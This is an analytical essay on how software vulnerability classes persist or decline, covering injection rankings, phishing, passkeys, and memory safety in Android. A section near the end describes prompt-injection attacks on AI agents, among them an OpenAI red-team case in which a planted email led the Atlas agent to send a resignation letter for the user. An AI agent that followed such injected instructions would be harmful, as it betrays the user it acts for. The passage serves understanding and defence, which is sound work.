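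Rejecting suspicious input doesn't solve this. OWASP recommends checking input against what the site expects but warns that this is not a complete defence, because many applications have to accept special characters. The name O'Brien contains an apostrophe, and programmers discussing HTML on a forum need to post tags.

Parameterised queries work because the database accepts the command and the values separately. A browser usually receives a page as one piece of text, so the software that assembles the page has to keep code and data separate. Web frameworks, which are ready-made foundations for websites, can do this automatically, but for years many developers had to do it themselves. Each cross-site scripting flaw therefore had a fix, but a secure default for the whole class took longer to arrive.

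### Injection in the OWASP Top 10

OWASP's list of the most serious web security risks is the longest-running record of how specialists have ranked these flaws. The Record's *OWASP Top 10 ranking has a new leader after ten years* (2021) shows the editions from 2004 to 2021, and OWASP (2004) compares the 2004 list with the first, from 2003.

| Edition | Injection | Cross-site scripting | Buffer overflow |
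|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 2004 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 2007 | 2 | 1 | Not listed |
| 2010 | 1 | 2 | Not listed |
| 2013 | 1 | 3 | Not listed |
| 2017 | 1 | 7 | Not listed |
| 2021 | 3 | Part of injection | Not listed |
| 2025 | 5 | Part of injection | Not listed |

Injection rose on OWASP's list until about 2010, stayed at the top for several years and then fell. Some of this movement comes from OWASP changing how it made the list several times, so the rankings alone don't establish that injection was most serious around 2010.

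Injection's sixth place in 2003 and 2004 probably understates the problem. Unchecked input, a cause of both injection and cross-site scripting, ranked first in both years. OWASP mapped both flaws to "Input Validation" in a table linking its categories to another classification. The 2003 edition also used a narrower name for injection, "Command Injection Flaws". Experts set the 2004 order by consensus, with no stated measurements behind it.

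In 2007 OWASP switched to using vulnerability data for its Top 10. According to OWASP's *Top 10 2007 WIKI FORMAT TEST* (2007), the team took MITRE's figures on flaws published in 2006, picked the ten most important web problems and tried to preserve their order. MITRE's *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* ranked cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second in both 2005 and 2006, and they took the same places on OWASP's list. Injection's jump from sixth to second therefore coincided with a change of method. Some of the rise was surely real, since the web was also growing quickly, but we can't tell from the ranks how much was due to the new method.

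OWASP dropped buffer overflow in the same edition because it did not apply to most web applications, which rarely use C or C++ directly. Across all software, CVE (2006) reported that buffer overflows had been the most common type year after year until 2005 and were fourth in 2006 at the time of writing. MITRE found that they were still the most common issue in advisories from operating system makers. Someone who relied on the OWASP list alone could easily conclude that the industry had solved the problem, but Microsoft was still patching it hundreds of times a year in 2019.

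In 2010, the team began ranking by risk instead of prevalence alone (OWASP, 2013), and injection overtook cross-site scripting in that edition. A successful SQL injection can expose an entire database, while cross-site scripting usually harms the people who open an affected page. A ranking that takes damage into account would therefore favour injection even if neither flaw had become more or less common. Injection's first place in 2010, 2013 and 2017 does not show that it was the most widespread flaw in those years.

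The 2021 edition merged cross-site scripting into injection, yet injection still fell to third place. The drop is weaker evidence of a real decline than it appears, because the ranking also depended on scores for how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it does. Adding a frequent but less damaging flaw could raise the category's frequency and lower its average damage, so the merger could have moved its rank in either direction.

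For its 2025 list, OWASP ranked 12 categories using contributed data. It chose eight of the final ten from that data and let a survey of practitioners promote the other two. The contributors, many of them companies that sell security tests or testing tools, supplied prevalence figures for each year since 2021. OWASP combined these with average exploitability and impact scores from the CVE catalogue. It uses the survey because test data lag behind practice. Researchers have to find a new weakness, work out how to test for it and build the test into their tools, which can take years.

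Injection fell from third to fifth in 2025 partly because of greater concern about another problem, software supply chain failures. Survey respondents voted overwhelmingly for that category, one of the two that moved above injection. It has the fewest occurrences in the data, though its flaws have the highest average scores for exploitability and impact.

### Rates instead of ranks

The share of tested applications with a given flaw would be better evidence of decline than the flaw's rank in the OWASP Top 10. For the 2021 edition, contributors tested 94% of applications for some form of injection and found 274,228 occurrences. OWASP reports an average incidence rate of 3.37% and a maximum of 19.09%.

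The 3.37% figure averages the rates of 33 types of weakness, including obscure ones such as injection into XML queries. It doesn't measure how common SQL injection is, and the share of applications with at least one injection flaw could be considerably higher. If 10% of applications had cross-site scripting and 1% had each of the other 32 types, the average would be about 1.3%, even though at least 10% of applications would have an injection flaw.

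The rates also can't show whether there was a peak around 2010, because OWASP has no comparable rates for the 2004 list, which came from expert opinion, or the 2007 list, which came from published flaws. OWASP's introduction to the 2025 list gives average rates for broken access control (3.73%), misconfiguration (3.00%) and cryptographic failures (3.80%), but for injection it says only that cross-site scripting has high frequency and low impact, while SQL injection has low frequency and high impact.

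The description is still useful because it distinguishes between two flaws that share a single rank. According to application testers, SQL injection had become uncommon by 2025, but cross-site scripting had not. The low frequency of SQL injection is also relevant to a more direct disagreement between two authorities.

### Rarely seen in websites, second on MITRE's list

In December 2025, David C wrote that by 2010 SQL had become a core part of many websites, few of which had protected themselves, and that SQL injection is now rarely seen in websites. The same month, MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* ranked cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second, up from third a year earlier. These accounts appear to conflict on whether SQL injection is declining or getting worse.

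They measure different things. As MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) explains, the ranking uses 39,080 CVE records published between June 2024 and June 2025. For each type of weakness, MITRE calculates:

score = frequency × severity × 100

Frequency is the number of records with a given weakness, rescaled so that the rarest weakness gets 0 and the most common gets 1. Severity is the average severity of those records, rescaled the same way. Neither number depends on how many websites or companies run the affected software.

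A CVE record usually describes a flaw in a product that other people install or use. If a shop finds SQL injection in a website it built for itself, it normally just corrects the code and nobody creates a record, so most of the websites David C had in mind are outside MITRE's data. But an add-on for a publishing system such as WordPress can get a record for each flaw even if hardly anyone uses it. If researchers find one SQL injection flaw in each of 1,000 little-known add-ons, MITRE's count rises by 1,000. If each add-on runs on 100 sites, at most 100,000 sites are affected, a tiny part of the web.

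OWASP's 2025 figures support this explanation. OWASP reports that injection has more CVE records than any other category on its list, and that SQL injection has a low frequency. We would expect both if the flaw were rare in the applications people test but common in CVE records.

Far more SQL injection flaws must be published each year now than in 2006, even if the share of websites with the flaw has fallen a great deal. Dark Reading's *Cross-Site Scripting* (2006) reported MITRE's figures from a sample of CVE records, in which 21.5% of the 2006 flaws were cross-site scripting and 14% were SQL injection. The catalogue was growing by about 150 records a week, or roughly 7,800 a year, which implies around 1,700 cross-site scripting flaws and 1,100 SQL injection flaws a year. In the 2025 data, the annual count rose by more than 3,000 for cross-site scripting and almost 1,000 for SQL injection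 over the previous year.

Some of this increase comes from better record-keeping. The catalogue now adds about five times as many flaws a year as it did in 2006, and publishers classify more of them. MITRE found that publishers had assigned a weakness type to 67% of the records in the 2025 data, up from 53% a year earlier. Records without a type aren't counted as SQL injection, so classifying more records raises the count even when developers make no more mistakes.

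Still, the two sources could both be right, though this isn't proven. David C gives no figures for the peak in 2010 or for how rare the flaw is today, and OWASP's data come from applications that somebody chose to test. Those are unlikely to include a website that hasn't been updated since 2009, which is also more likely to have SQL injection. The decline in ordinary websites is probably real, since two independent sources describe the flaw as uncommon, but neither shows how large the decline was.

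This explanation works only for SQL injection. Cross-site scripting is still common in tested applications more than twenty years after OWASP first listed it, and it ranks first on MITRE's list, so there is no conflict to explain. Its fall from first to seventh on OWASP's list between 2007 and 2017 may reflect some progress, but OWASP's change to ranking by risk would also have lowered it.

In MITRE's 2025 counts for KEV, the US list of exploited flaws, cross-site scripting and SQL injection again both fall well below their ranks.

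| Weakness | MITRE rank, 2025 | Flaws in KEV |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 7 |
| SQL injection | 2 | 4 |
| Writing outside the intended memory | 5 | 12 |
| Use-after-free | 7 | 14 |
| Operating-system command injection | 9 | 20 |

Operating-system command injection, in which a program puts a visitor's text into a command that the operating system runs, has the most entries of any weakness in the top 25. It has the same root cause as SQL injection and a similar fix, which is to pass the name of the program to run separately from its inputs. It gives attackers direct control of a machine, whereas SQL injection often gives access only to a database and cross-site scripting only to a visitor's browser. The counts are small and include only attacks that somebody noticed, but they suggest that injection is still a serious threat even if attackers rarely use its two most frequently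 reported forms.

### MOVEit, 2023

Even when few flaws are exploited, the resulting breaches can be very large. Attacks on MOVEit Transfer, a file-transfer application made by Progress Software, led the FBI and CISA to issue their SQL injection alert in March 2024. Companies and public bodies used the application to exchange large files, often containing personal records, through a web page that anyone on the internet could reach. In late May 2023, a criminal group known as Cl0p began using a SQL injection flaw in that page to steal the files, and then threatened to publish them. Progress released a patch on 31 May, after the thefts had started, so even customers who installed updates immediately were exposed at first.

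None of the thousands of organisations affected had written the faulty code or had a practical way to check it. MITRE's data counts such a flaw as one record, the same as a flaw in an add-on with 100 users, and a survey of websites could miss it. A vulnerability class can become rare in most software and still cause great harm if one of the remaining flaws is in a product that many organisations trust with their data.

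The MOVEit attack came more than 24 years after the Phrack article and about 13 years after the peak that David C describes. MOVEit's developers could have prevented it with the existing defence, but they needed to use that defence in every query that handled outside input, and in a large product a single exception was enough to allow the attack.

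## Risk that is managed and never closed: phishing

SQL injection and memory corruption are mistakes in code, so programmers can remove them by rewriting it. Phishing exploits a person's judgement. An attacker sends a message that seems to come from a bank, an employer or a colleague, and the reader does what it asks. No patch stops people from believing a convincing lie, which is the strongest reason to think that some vulnerability classes will never be eliminated. But one common form of phishing, password theft, has a fix that works without improving anyone's judgement.

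### How phishing works

To steal a password, an attacker copies a company's login page, puts the copy at an address that resembles the real one, and sends out a link with a reason to hurry, such as a warning that an account is about to close. The victim types a username and password into the copy, and the attacker uses them on the real site. The fake page can then send the victim to the real one, so the victim may never notice.

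Jerry Felix and Chris Hauck described phishing in 1987, at a conference for users of Hewlett-Packard computers. The word itself appeared in the mid-1990s, when attackers posed as staff of the internet provider America Online and asked subscribers for their passwords. The 1987 description came about a decade before the best-known early description of SQL injection.

### Phishing's share of breaches

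Verizon, an American telecoms company, collects breach cases each year from investigators, police forces and insurers for its Data Breach Investigations Report. The report counts an incident as a breach only if someone confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. Recent editions sort breaches by how the attacker first got in.

| Edition | Phishing as the way in | Method | Breaches left out |
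|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15% | Some breaches counted under two ways in | Staff errors and misuse of access |
| 2025 | About 15% | One way in per breach; 9,891 breaches | Staff errors and misuse of access |
| 2026 | 16% | One way in per breach; 19,905 breaches | Staff errors and misuse of access |

The 2024 share comes from Verdict's *Verizon data breach report highlights human element risks*, and a reprint by the security company Balbix (2024) shows which breaches Verizon left out. In Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025), switching to counting one way in per breach cut the previous year's share for stolen credentials from 38% to 31% but did not change phishing's share. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) puts phishing at 16% in both of the last two years, one percentage point above the rounded figure in the 2025 text.

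Older editions gave much higher numbers, such as 32% in 2019 and 36% in 2021. Those were shares of breaches in which phishing played any part, and the totals included errors and misuse by staff. Because the 36% and 15% figures measure different things, they don't show that phishing more than halved in three years.

In the 2026 edition, attacks on software flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). CipherWatch's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) mistakenly reported that they had overtaken phishing, which they had already passed in the 2025 edition. Stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%, so phishing rose to second place without any change in its share.

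By Verizon's percentages, about 3,200 breaches in the 2026 edition began with phishing, twice as many as a year earlier. Phishing's share held steady, but the total number of breaches in the data doubled. That share probably understates phishing, because investigators often cannot tell where an attacker got a stolen password, and Verizon warns that some came from earlier phishing that nobody noticed.

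### Filtering and training

Companies mostly defend against phishing by reducing the number of successful attacks, for example with filters that remove suspicious messages before anyone reads them. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) describes UC San Diego Health, a hospital group that has some 23,000 employees and receives about 30 million emails a month. Its filter blocks half of them. Even with a 99.9% success rate, roughly 15,000 potentially malicious emails could still get through each month, about two for every three employees.

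Employers train staff to deal with the phishing that remains. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this training at a large healthcare organisation, which other accounts identify as the same hospital group. In an eight-month randomised controlled experiment, they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. They studied the annual security course and "embedded" training, which employees see after they fall for a simulated attack.

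The benefits of training were small. HR Dive reports no significant difference between recently trained employees and others in how often they fell for the emails. Witts, in *Phishing Training Falls Short*, puts the overall reduction at 1.7% but does not specify whether this means percentage points. If 100 of every 1,000 untrained employees clicked, a drop of 1.7 percentage points would leave 83, and a relative drop of 1.7% would leave 98.

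One reason may be that few employees studied the material. About 75% spent a minute or less on it, and a third closed the page without engaging with it. According to the University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training*, employees who completed interactive training did better in later tests. This is weaker evidence than the main result because employees chose whether to finish, and careful employees may have been more likely to finish.

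Companies that sell training report much larger effects. KnowBe4, one of the best known, claims that a year of training reduces clicks by 86%, from a starting rate of about one employee in three. The figure compares click rates before and after training, with no untrained group, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from training rather than other changes, such as better filters or staff learning to recognise the test emails.

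In Verizon's 2025 figures, the median click rate among companies that ran regular training and simulations settled at about 1.5%, which Verizon took as a possible limit on what training can achieve. In the hospital experiment, 56% of employees clicked at least one malicious link, according to SC Magazine UK's *Research*. The difference in method doesn't fully explain the gap. If each employee had a 1.5% chance of clicking each email, only about 14% would click at least once in ten emails. A rate of 56% implies a chance of roughly 8% per email, so the hospital's simulated emails were probably more convincing.

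Even a 1.5% click rate is enough for an attacker, who usually needs only one victim. If an attacker emails 200 employees and each has an independent 1.5% chance of clicking, the chance that nobody clicks is 0.985^200, or about 5%, so the attacker has about a 95% chance of getting at least one click. Halving the click rate would only reduce that chance to about 78%.

Training seems to increase reporting more than it reduces clicks. DomainTools quotes Verizon's 2025 finding that 21% of employees with recent training reported a simulated phishing email, against a base rate of 5%, while training reduced clicks by only 5% in relative terms. Early reports let the security team delete the message from other inboxes and reset the passwords of anyone who fell for it. Security Magazine's *Verizon 2024 Data Breach Report shows the risk of the human element* (2024) adds that 11% of people who clicked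 in simulations also reported the email. Verizon did not assign the training at random, and companies that train often may also make reporting easier, but the difference in reporting rates is large enough that training probably explains some of it.

### Security keys and passkeys

A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. When an employee registers it with a website, the device creates a pair of linked numbers, a public key and a private key, for that site's address. The site stores the public key, and the private key never leaves the device. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, the browser adds the address of the page it is displaying, and the device signs both with the private key. The site then uses the public key to check the signature.

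If an attacker lures the employee to a forged page, the address is different, so the device has no private key for it. Even if the employee believes the page is real, the device signs nothing and there is no password to type. A passkey works the same way, except that a phone or computer holds the private key and can usually copy it to the owner's other devices.

This counts as a fix for password theft on any account that accepts no weaker way of signing in. It works because a computer can check whether a page is real or forged.

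Google began requiring its staff to use security keys in early 2017. In July 2018 it told the journalist Brian Krebs that it knew of no successful phishing of a work account among its more than 85,000 employees since the change. Google had no comparison group, and its figures would not include undetected takeovers. A 2022 attack on the internet company Cloudflare gives better evidence of how the keys help. Cloudflare reported that attackers sent its employees text messages linking to a fake login page, and three employees entered their passwords. The attackers still could not log in, because each account also required a security key. A very similar attack at about the same time succeeded against Twilio, another technology company, which gave its staff security keys only afterwards.

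Passkey adoption has grown quickly but is incomplete. By October 2024, Google counted more than 800 million accounts that had used a passkey. But many services that accept passkeys also keep the password as a backup, and an attacker can use a forged page to collect it. Many organisations have yet to adopt even weaker protection, such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. In Verizon's 2026 data on companies' outside suppliers, only 23% had fully corrected missing or badly configured multifactor authentication on their cloud accounts.

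### What attackers turned to

As more companies added a second step to their logins, attackers found ways around it. Because of how they work, security keys stop only some of these attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Does a security key stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary-in-the-middle | Relays the victim's password and code to the real site and keeps the session token | Yes |
| Prompt bombing | Sends login requests to the victim's phone until the victim approves one | Yes |
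| SIM swapping | Moves the victim's phone number to another SIM card to receive login codes | Yes |
| Token theft by malware | Copies the session token after a genuine login | No |
| Call to the help desk | Poses as an employee who has lost a device and asks for a new login | Not if staff agree to the request |
| Payment fraud | Poses as a manager or supplier and asks for money | No |

In 2025, Verizon found in logs from Microsoft 365 accounts that token theft was the most common method in attacks meant to get around multifactor authentication, at 31%. But adversary-in-the-middle attacks, SIM swapping and similar hijacking, and the copying of stored passwords appeared in only 4% of all breaches. Attackers have little reason to use a harder method where a password alone is enough.

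Some attackers have also moved from email to phones. In Verizon's 2026 edition, 6% of ways in were pretexting, in which the attacker builds trust with an invented story, often by phone. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that IBM studied 602 breached organisations and found voice or text-message phishing in 17% of attacks and social engineering, such as impersonating a help desk, in 13%. Social engineering means manipulating people into giving access or information, and phishing is its best-known form.

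Verizon reported that simulated attacks by phone and text had a 40% higher click rate than those by email. The absolute difference is small, with medians of 2% and 1.4% (Help Net Security, *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, 2026). The comparison is tentative because Verizon had only 35 simulated campaigns that did not use email. Verizon said in its press release that attackers are moving to phones because people have become better at spotting phishing emails. That is plausible, but Verizon's data don't establish it, and attackers may also prefer phones because company email filters do not cover them.

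Payment fraud is a clear example of an attack with no technical fix. According to FBI figures cited by Verizon, victims transferred more than $6.3 billion in business email scams in 2024, with a median loss of around $50,000. In one version, an accounts clerk receives an email with new bank details for a supplier. Suppliers do change banks, so a fraudulent email can be identical to an honest one, and no filter can tell them apart from the text alone. A security key verifies the clerk's identity, but not whether the supplier's request is genuine.

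Companies benefit from rules that apply whether or not an email looks suspicious. The clerk can call the supplier on a number already on file, or the company can require a second person to approve large payments. Companies with such rules assume that someone will believe the lie, and they try to limit the loss.

These attacks are a good argument that deception as a whole will remain a managed risk. Phishing's steady share is weaker evidence because it has two causes that Verizon's figures don't separate. Some account owners have not adopted an existing fix, which is also why SQL injection persisted, and some attacks exploit trust in ways that no fix covers.

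### Prompt injection as social engineering

OpenAI has compared prompt injection with phishing and social engineering in several posts. In *Understanding prompt injections* (November 2025), it called prompt injection a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI and compared the attacks to phishing emails, which trick people into giving away sensitive information. It also said it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection widely.

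A month later, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a web browser in which an AI agent can read pages and click for the user. OpenAI had trained another model to attack the agent and find weaknesses. In one test, the attacking model sent a user an email that instructed the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

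OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes the fullest case for the comparison. Early attacks could be as simple as a direct order written into a Wikipedia article. As models became better at ignoring such orders, attackers began to add false context. In an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, an email about a company restructuring listed ordinary tasks, then claimed that the reader's AI assistant had full authorisation to send an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked in half of OpenAI's tests with one particular user request. OpenAI argues that filters for malicious text usually miss such emails because recognising them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, which is also the problem facing the clerk with the supplier's new bank details.

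OpenAI therefore recommends treating an AI agent like a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so software caps the refunds and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI advises developers to build the controls that a human in the same position should have.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to comparing prompt injection with social engineering, because people can learn to resist social engineering, whereas prompt injection needs a technical fix from OpenAI. It argues that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least makes it seem acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do. The concern about responsibility is fair, since OpenAI sells these agents and benefits if customers see some failures as normal. The point about training is weaker, because the hospital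 experiment found that training people achieves little. Training a model may even work better in one respect, because OpenAI trained a new version of the Atlas agent against attacks it had found and gave it to every user, whereas an employer has to train each person separately.

A shared model also has a disadvantage, because an attack that works on one copy is likely to work on many others, while two employees will often react differently to the same email. Attackers can also test a model far more often than they can test a person, who may become suspicious after the second strange email. OpenAI's attacking model relied on this, repeatedly trying an attack in a simulator, studying the result and revising the attack before choosing a final version.

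Phishing is also an incomplete comparison for prompt injection. An employee who reads a stranger's email knows that it came from a stranger, who cannot give orders. As David C of the NCSC points out, current models have no boundary between instructions and data. Some prompt injections therefore succeed because the model is deceived, as a person would be, and others because it treats any text it reads as a possible order. People are much less prone to the second failure, so the record of phishing is weak evidence of whether engineers can remove it.

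The comparison is most useful for choosing defences. ChatGPT has a safeguard called Safe Url, which looks for cases where the assistant would send information from a conversation to a third party. Like a security key, it checks where the information is going, so it does not depend on judging whether the message was honest. If it finds such a case, ChatGPT either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Confirmation leaves the decision to a person, and people sometimes approve requests they did not make, which is why prompt bombing works. Blocking is therefore safer, though it also stops transfers the user wanted.

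## Decline once the safe way is the default: Android and web frameworks

The hopeful view is that vulnerability classes decline once a secure default means developers no longer have to remember the fix. The best evidence for this comes from Google, which changed the defaults for Android and its own websites. Memory corruption fell sharply in Android, and cross-site scripting almost disappeared from hundreds of Google's web applications.

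### Memory flaws in Android

Most of Android's existing code is in C and C++. Around 2019 the Android team began writing new code in memory-safe languages. It used Java and Kotlin, which manage memory automatically, for many components, and later Rust for low-level ones that it would otherwise have written in C++. The team left most of the old code unchanged except to fix bugs. Android 13 was the first release in which most of the new code was in a memory-safe language, according to Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022).

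The table covers fixed flaws that Google lists in its Android security bulletins. The 2022 post describes them as critical or high severity. The last column is each count divided by its share.

| Year | Memory flaws | Share of all flaws | Other flaws (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 150 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected) | 24% | about 115 |
| 2025 | Not given | Below 20% | Not known |

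In its 2024 update, Google projected the year's figure from the 27 memory flaws it had counted by September. Vander Stoep (2025) reported the 2025 share in *Rust in Android* two months before the end of the year, but expected it to change little.

The number of memory flaws fell by 84% in five years, as did their share of the total, though by less. The number rose slightly in 2023, when Google received unusually many reports. The share fell partly because other flaws became more numerous. If those had stayed at about 70 a year, memory flaws would have made up 34% of the total in 2024 instead of 24%. Researchers who find fewer memory flaws may spend more time looking for other kinds, which would explain some of the increase in other flaws.

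The flaws that remained were also less dangerous on average. In 2022 memory flaws were 36% of the total but 86% of those Google rated critical and 89% of those attackers could exploit remotely. A memory flaw can give the attacker everything the affected process can reach, including a route into other processes, while a mistake in a permission check usually exposes one kind of information to an app already on the phone.

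In the same years, Google also added Scudo, a memory allocator (software that assigns and frees memory) built to resist attacks, added tools that detect memory errors on phones in use, and did more fuzzing. Google argues that these changes cannot explain the whole decline, because other projects adopted similar tools without a comparable drop. Microsoft's share stayed flat at 70%, which supports this argument, since its developers also had static analysis and fuzzing.

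### One near-miss in five million lines

Rust prevents most memory flaws when a tool called a compiler translates the code into a form the machine can run. The compiler tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use memory after its owner has released it. Some low-level work, such as controlling hardware or calling old C code, needs operations the compiler cannot check. Programmers have to put these inside blocks marked `unsafe`, which contain about 4% of Android's Rust code.

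By November 2025 Android had roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and Google had found one potential memory flaw in them. Vander Stoep therefore estimates 0.2 flaws per million lines. Google's historical figure for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million, 5,000 times higher.

The single flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a component that reads image files. According to The Hacker News, a security news site, it was in unsafe Rust and could have let an attacker run code remotely. Google fixed it before any public release. Scudo would also have blocked the attack. It surrounds large blocks of memory with areas that no program may touch, so the overflow crashed the program instead of overwriting other data. The crash helped Google's engineers find the flaw, although the crash reports did not at first make clear that an overflow was the cause.

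Google's estimate is fragile because it is based on one flaw, and another appeared a month later. In December 2025 the Linux kernel, which Android uses as its core, received its first CVE for Rust code, as Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Rust Code Sees Its First CVE Vulnerability* reports. The flaw was in a Rust version of Binder, the driver that passes messages between parts of Android. Two parts of the driver could change the same list at the same time and corrupt it. It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash* adds that the flaw could crash a machine but not let anyone take it over, and that the same announcement covered more than 150 flaws in the kernel's C code. Counting the Binder flaw would double Google's estimate to about 0.4 flaws per million lines.

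The age of the code is a bigger problem for the comparison, because security researchers have searched Android's C and C++ for many years, while most of its Rust is recent. *A Closer Look at the Security Risks in the Rust Ecosystem* (Zheng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) studied 433 flaws in publicly shared Rust packages and found that an average of 770 days passed between a flaw's introduction and its disclosure. Some flaws in Android's Rust code are therefore probably still hidden. But even if Google has found only one in a hundred of the flaws in that code, the true density would be 20 per million lines, still only a fiftieth of the figure for C and C++.

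Rust does not eliminate this class of flaw, however. Nearly two thirds of the flaws that Zheng and colleagues collected were memory errors or concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time, as in Binder. The flawed code contained more unsafe blocks and functions than the rest. Other organisations that adopt Rust may do less well than Google, because Android reviewers give unsafe code extra scrutiny, whereas anyone can publish a Rust package.

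### Why the old code could stay

In 2024 most of Android's code was still memory-unsafe. The number of memory flaws could fall anyway because these flaws are concentrated in new code and become rarer as the code ages.

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated the lifetimes of 5,914 flaws in 11 open-source projects written mainly in C and C++, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Chromium. A flaw's lifetime is the time between the change that introduced it and the change that fixed it. Developers rarely record when a flaw entered the code, so the researchers inferred the date from the history of the lines around each fix. They tested the method on 1,171 flaws whose origin was already known. Single estimates were often wrong by years, but the errors largely cancelled out, so the average was only 117 days too high.

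The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or about four years. The lifetimes closely followed an exponential distribution, the same pattern as radioactive decay:

share of flaws still unfixed after t days = e^(−t / 1,501)

Developers fix half of the flaws in about 1,040 days (1,501 × ln 2). Under this formula, about 30% remain after five years (e^(−1,825/1,501)), so new code has about 3.4 times as many of these flaws per line as five-year-old code. Google gives a ratio of 7.4 for Android and Chromium, where flaws last only about two and a half years on average.

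The decay depends on people finding and fixing the flaws. Code that nobody examines or patches stays as dangerous as it was when it was finished.

Suppose a product contains 1,000 hidden memory flaws. At the average rate in the study, people find and fix about 22% of the remaining flaws each year. In one version, developers keep writing unsafe code, which adds 220 new flaws a year. In the other, all new code is memory-safe from the first year, and nobody rewrites the old code.

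| Year | Fixed, unsafe code continues | Left at year's end | Fixed, unsafe code stops | Left at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 1,000 | 220 | 780 |
| 2 | 220 | 1,000 | 172 | 608 |
| 3 | 220 | 1,000 | 134 | 475 |
| 5 | 220 | 1,000 | 81 | 289 |
| 10 | 220 | 1,000 | 24 | 83 |

The first team fixes 2,200 flaws in ten years and ends with as many as it had at the start, which is a simplified version of what happened at Microsoft. The second team has removed more than 90% of its flaws by the tenth year, doing less work each year.

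Because no company can stop writing unsafe code overnight, Google simulated a gradual switch in which the code doubles every six years and developers take ten years to move new work to safe languages. By the end of the simulation, memory flaws had fallen considerably, even though the total amount of unsafe code had grown.

Android's count fell faster than the formula alone would suggest. If all new unsafe code had stopped in 2019 and flaws had decayed at the average rate in the study, the yearly count would have fallen from 223 to about 66 by 2024. At Google's faster rate, it would have fallen to about 30. The projected count was 36, close to the second figure, even though Android's developers had not stopped writing C++. By Vander Stoep's figures, they added more C++ than Rust every year until 2024, when the two were about level. Google also found the results better than its simulation had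 predicted and suggested that its work on making C and C++ safer may have helped. The change of language probably explains much of the decline, but not all of it.

The decay formula reflects only flaws that somebody found and fixed, because Alexopoulos and colleagues could not count the rest. Some flaws also last far longer than the average. Of the five oldest flaws with a known origin, four were in the Linux kernel and had survived about 5,000 days, or more than 13 years. Two of those four were in the code that handles USB devices, which researchers had already searched with fuzzers several times.

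Their study also suggests that ageing code is not enough by itself. They found no evidence that the 11 projects were introducing many fewer flaws over time, and the average lifetime of the flaws fixed each year rose by about 43 days a year. The projects had skilled developers and good tools, but they kept adding C and C++ code.

### Web pages that fail to compile

Developers who escape text by hand to prevent cross-site scripting sometimes miss a place that needs it, and reviewers do not catch every omission. Google acknowledges in its guidance that a reviewer may find checking hundreds of page templates less interesting than looking for new kinds of attack.

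Kern, an engineer who has led a Google team on preventing such flaws since 2012, took a different approach, which was to change the tools so that unsafe code is hard to write. Wang, Bangert and Kern, in *If It’s Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, explain how this works for scripts that run in the browser. Their example is a search page that takes the visitor's search words from the web address and displays them with this line:

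`keyword.innerHTML = untrustedInput;`

The browser treats anything assigned to `innerHTML` as part of the page's code, so an attacker can put a script in the page's address and send someone the link.

At Google the compiler rejects this line, wherever the text came from. The developer has to call a replacement function that accepts only a value of a special type, `SafeHtml`. Ordinary text does not have this type, and there are four ways to produce a value that does:

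- The developer types the text directly into the program, where no visitor can change it.
- A sanitiser removes every part of the text that might run as code.
- A template system builds the page and applies the right escaping for each position.
- A developer declares the text safe, and a security expert has to review that declaration.

The compiler only has to check the type, not trace the text back to its source, which may be several servers and databases away.

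Kern has also discussed applying this kind of design to SQL injection. A database library could accept only queries built from text in the program itself. The phone directory page in the Phrack article would then fail to compile, and its developer would have no easy alternative to a parameterised query.

Google turned on the check for all its JavaScript code in early 2018. As with Android, it did not require old code to be rewritten first. It automatically exempted existing files and applied the rules to new code, while some teams cleaned up their old files. By the end of 2020, fewer than 1% of more than a million JavaScript files were exempt from any of the checks. The burden on security staff was small. In the first five months for which Wang and colleagues analysed requests, reviewers received fewer than eight exemption requests a week, while developers submitted about 10,000 changes involving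 JavaScript each week.

Google has published three sets of results, which cover different groups of applications.

| Applications | Cross-site scripting flaws before | Flaws after |
|---|---|---|
| One flagship application | About 30 in 2011 | About 0 since September 2013 |
| One product, scripts in the browser only | 10 in the year before adoption | 2 in the next year, then 1 |
| Hundreds of applications on Google's secure frameworks | Not given | Fewer than one report a year in total |

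The first row comes from slides for a talk, *Preventing Security Bugs through Software Design*, and the second from Wang and colleagues. The third, the most impressive, comes from *Secure by Design* (Dworken and Weichselbaum, 2025), which reports it as a three-year average for all of these applications together. *Secure by Design* also reports that critical flaws such as cross-site scripting fell by more than a factor of ten across all of Google's web services, including those that have not fully adopted the frameworks.

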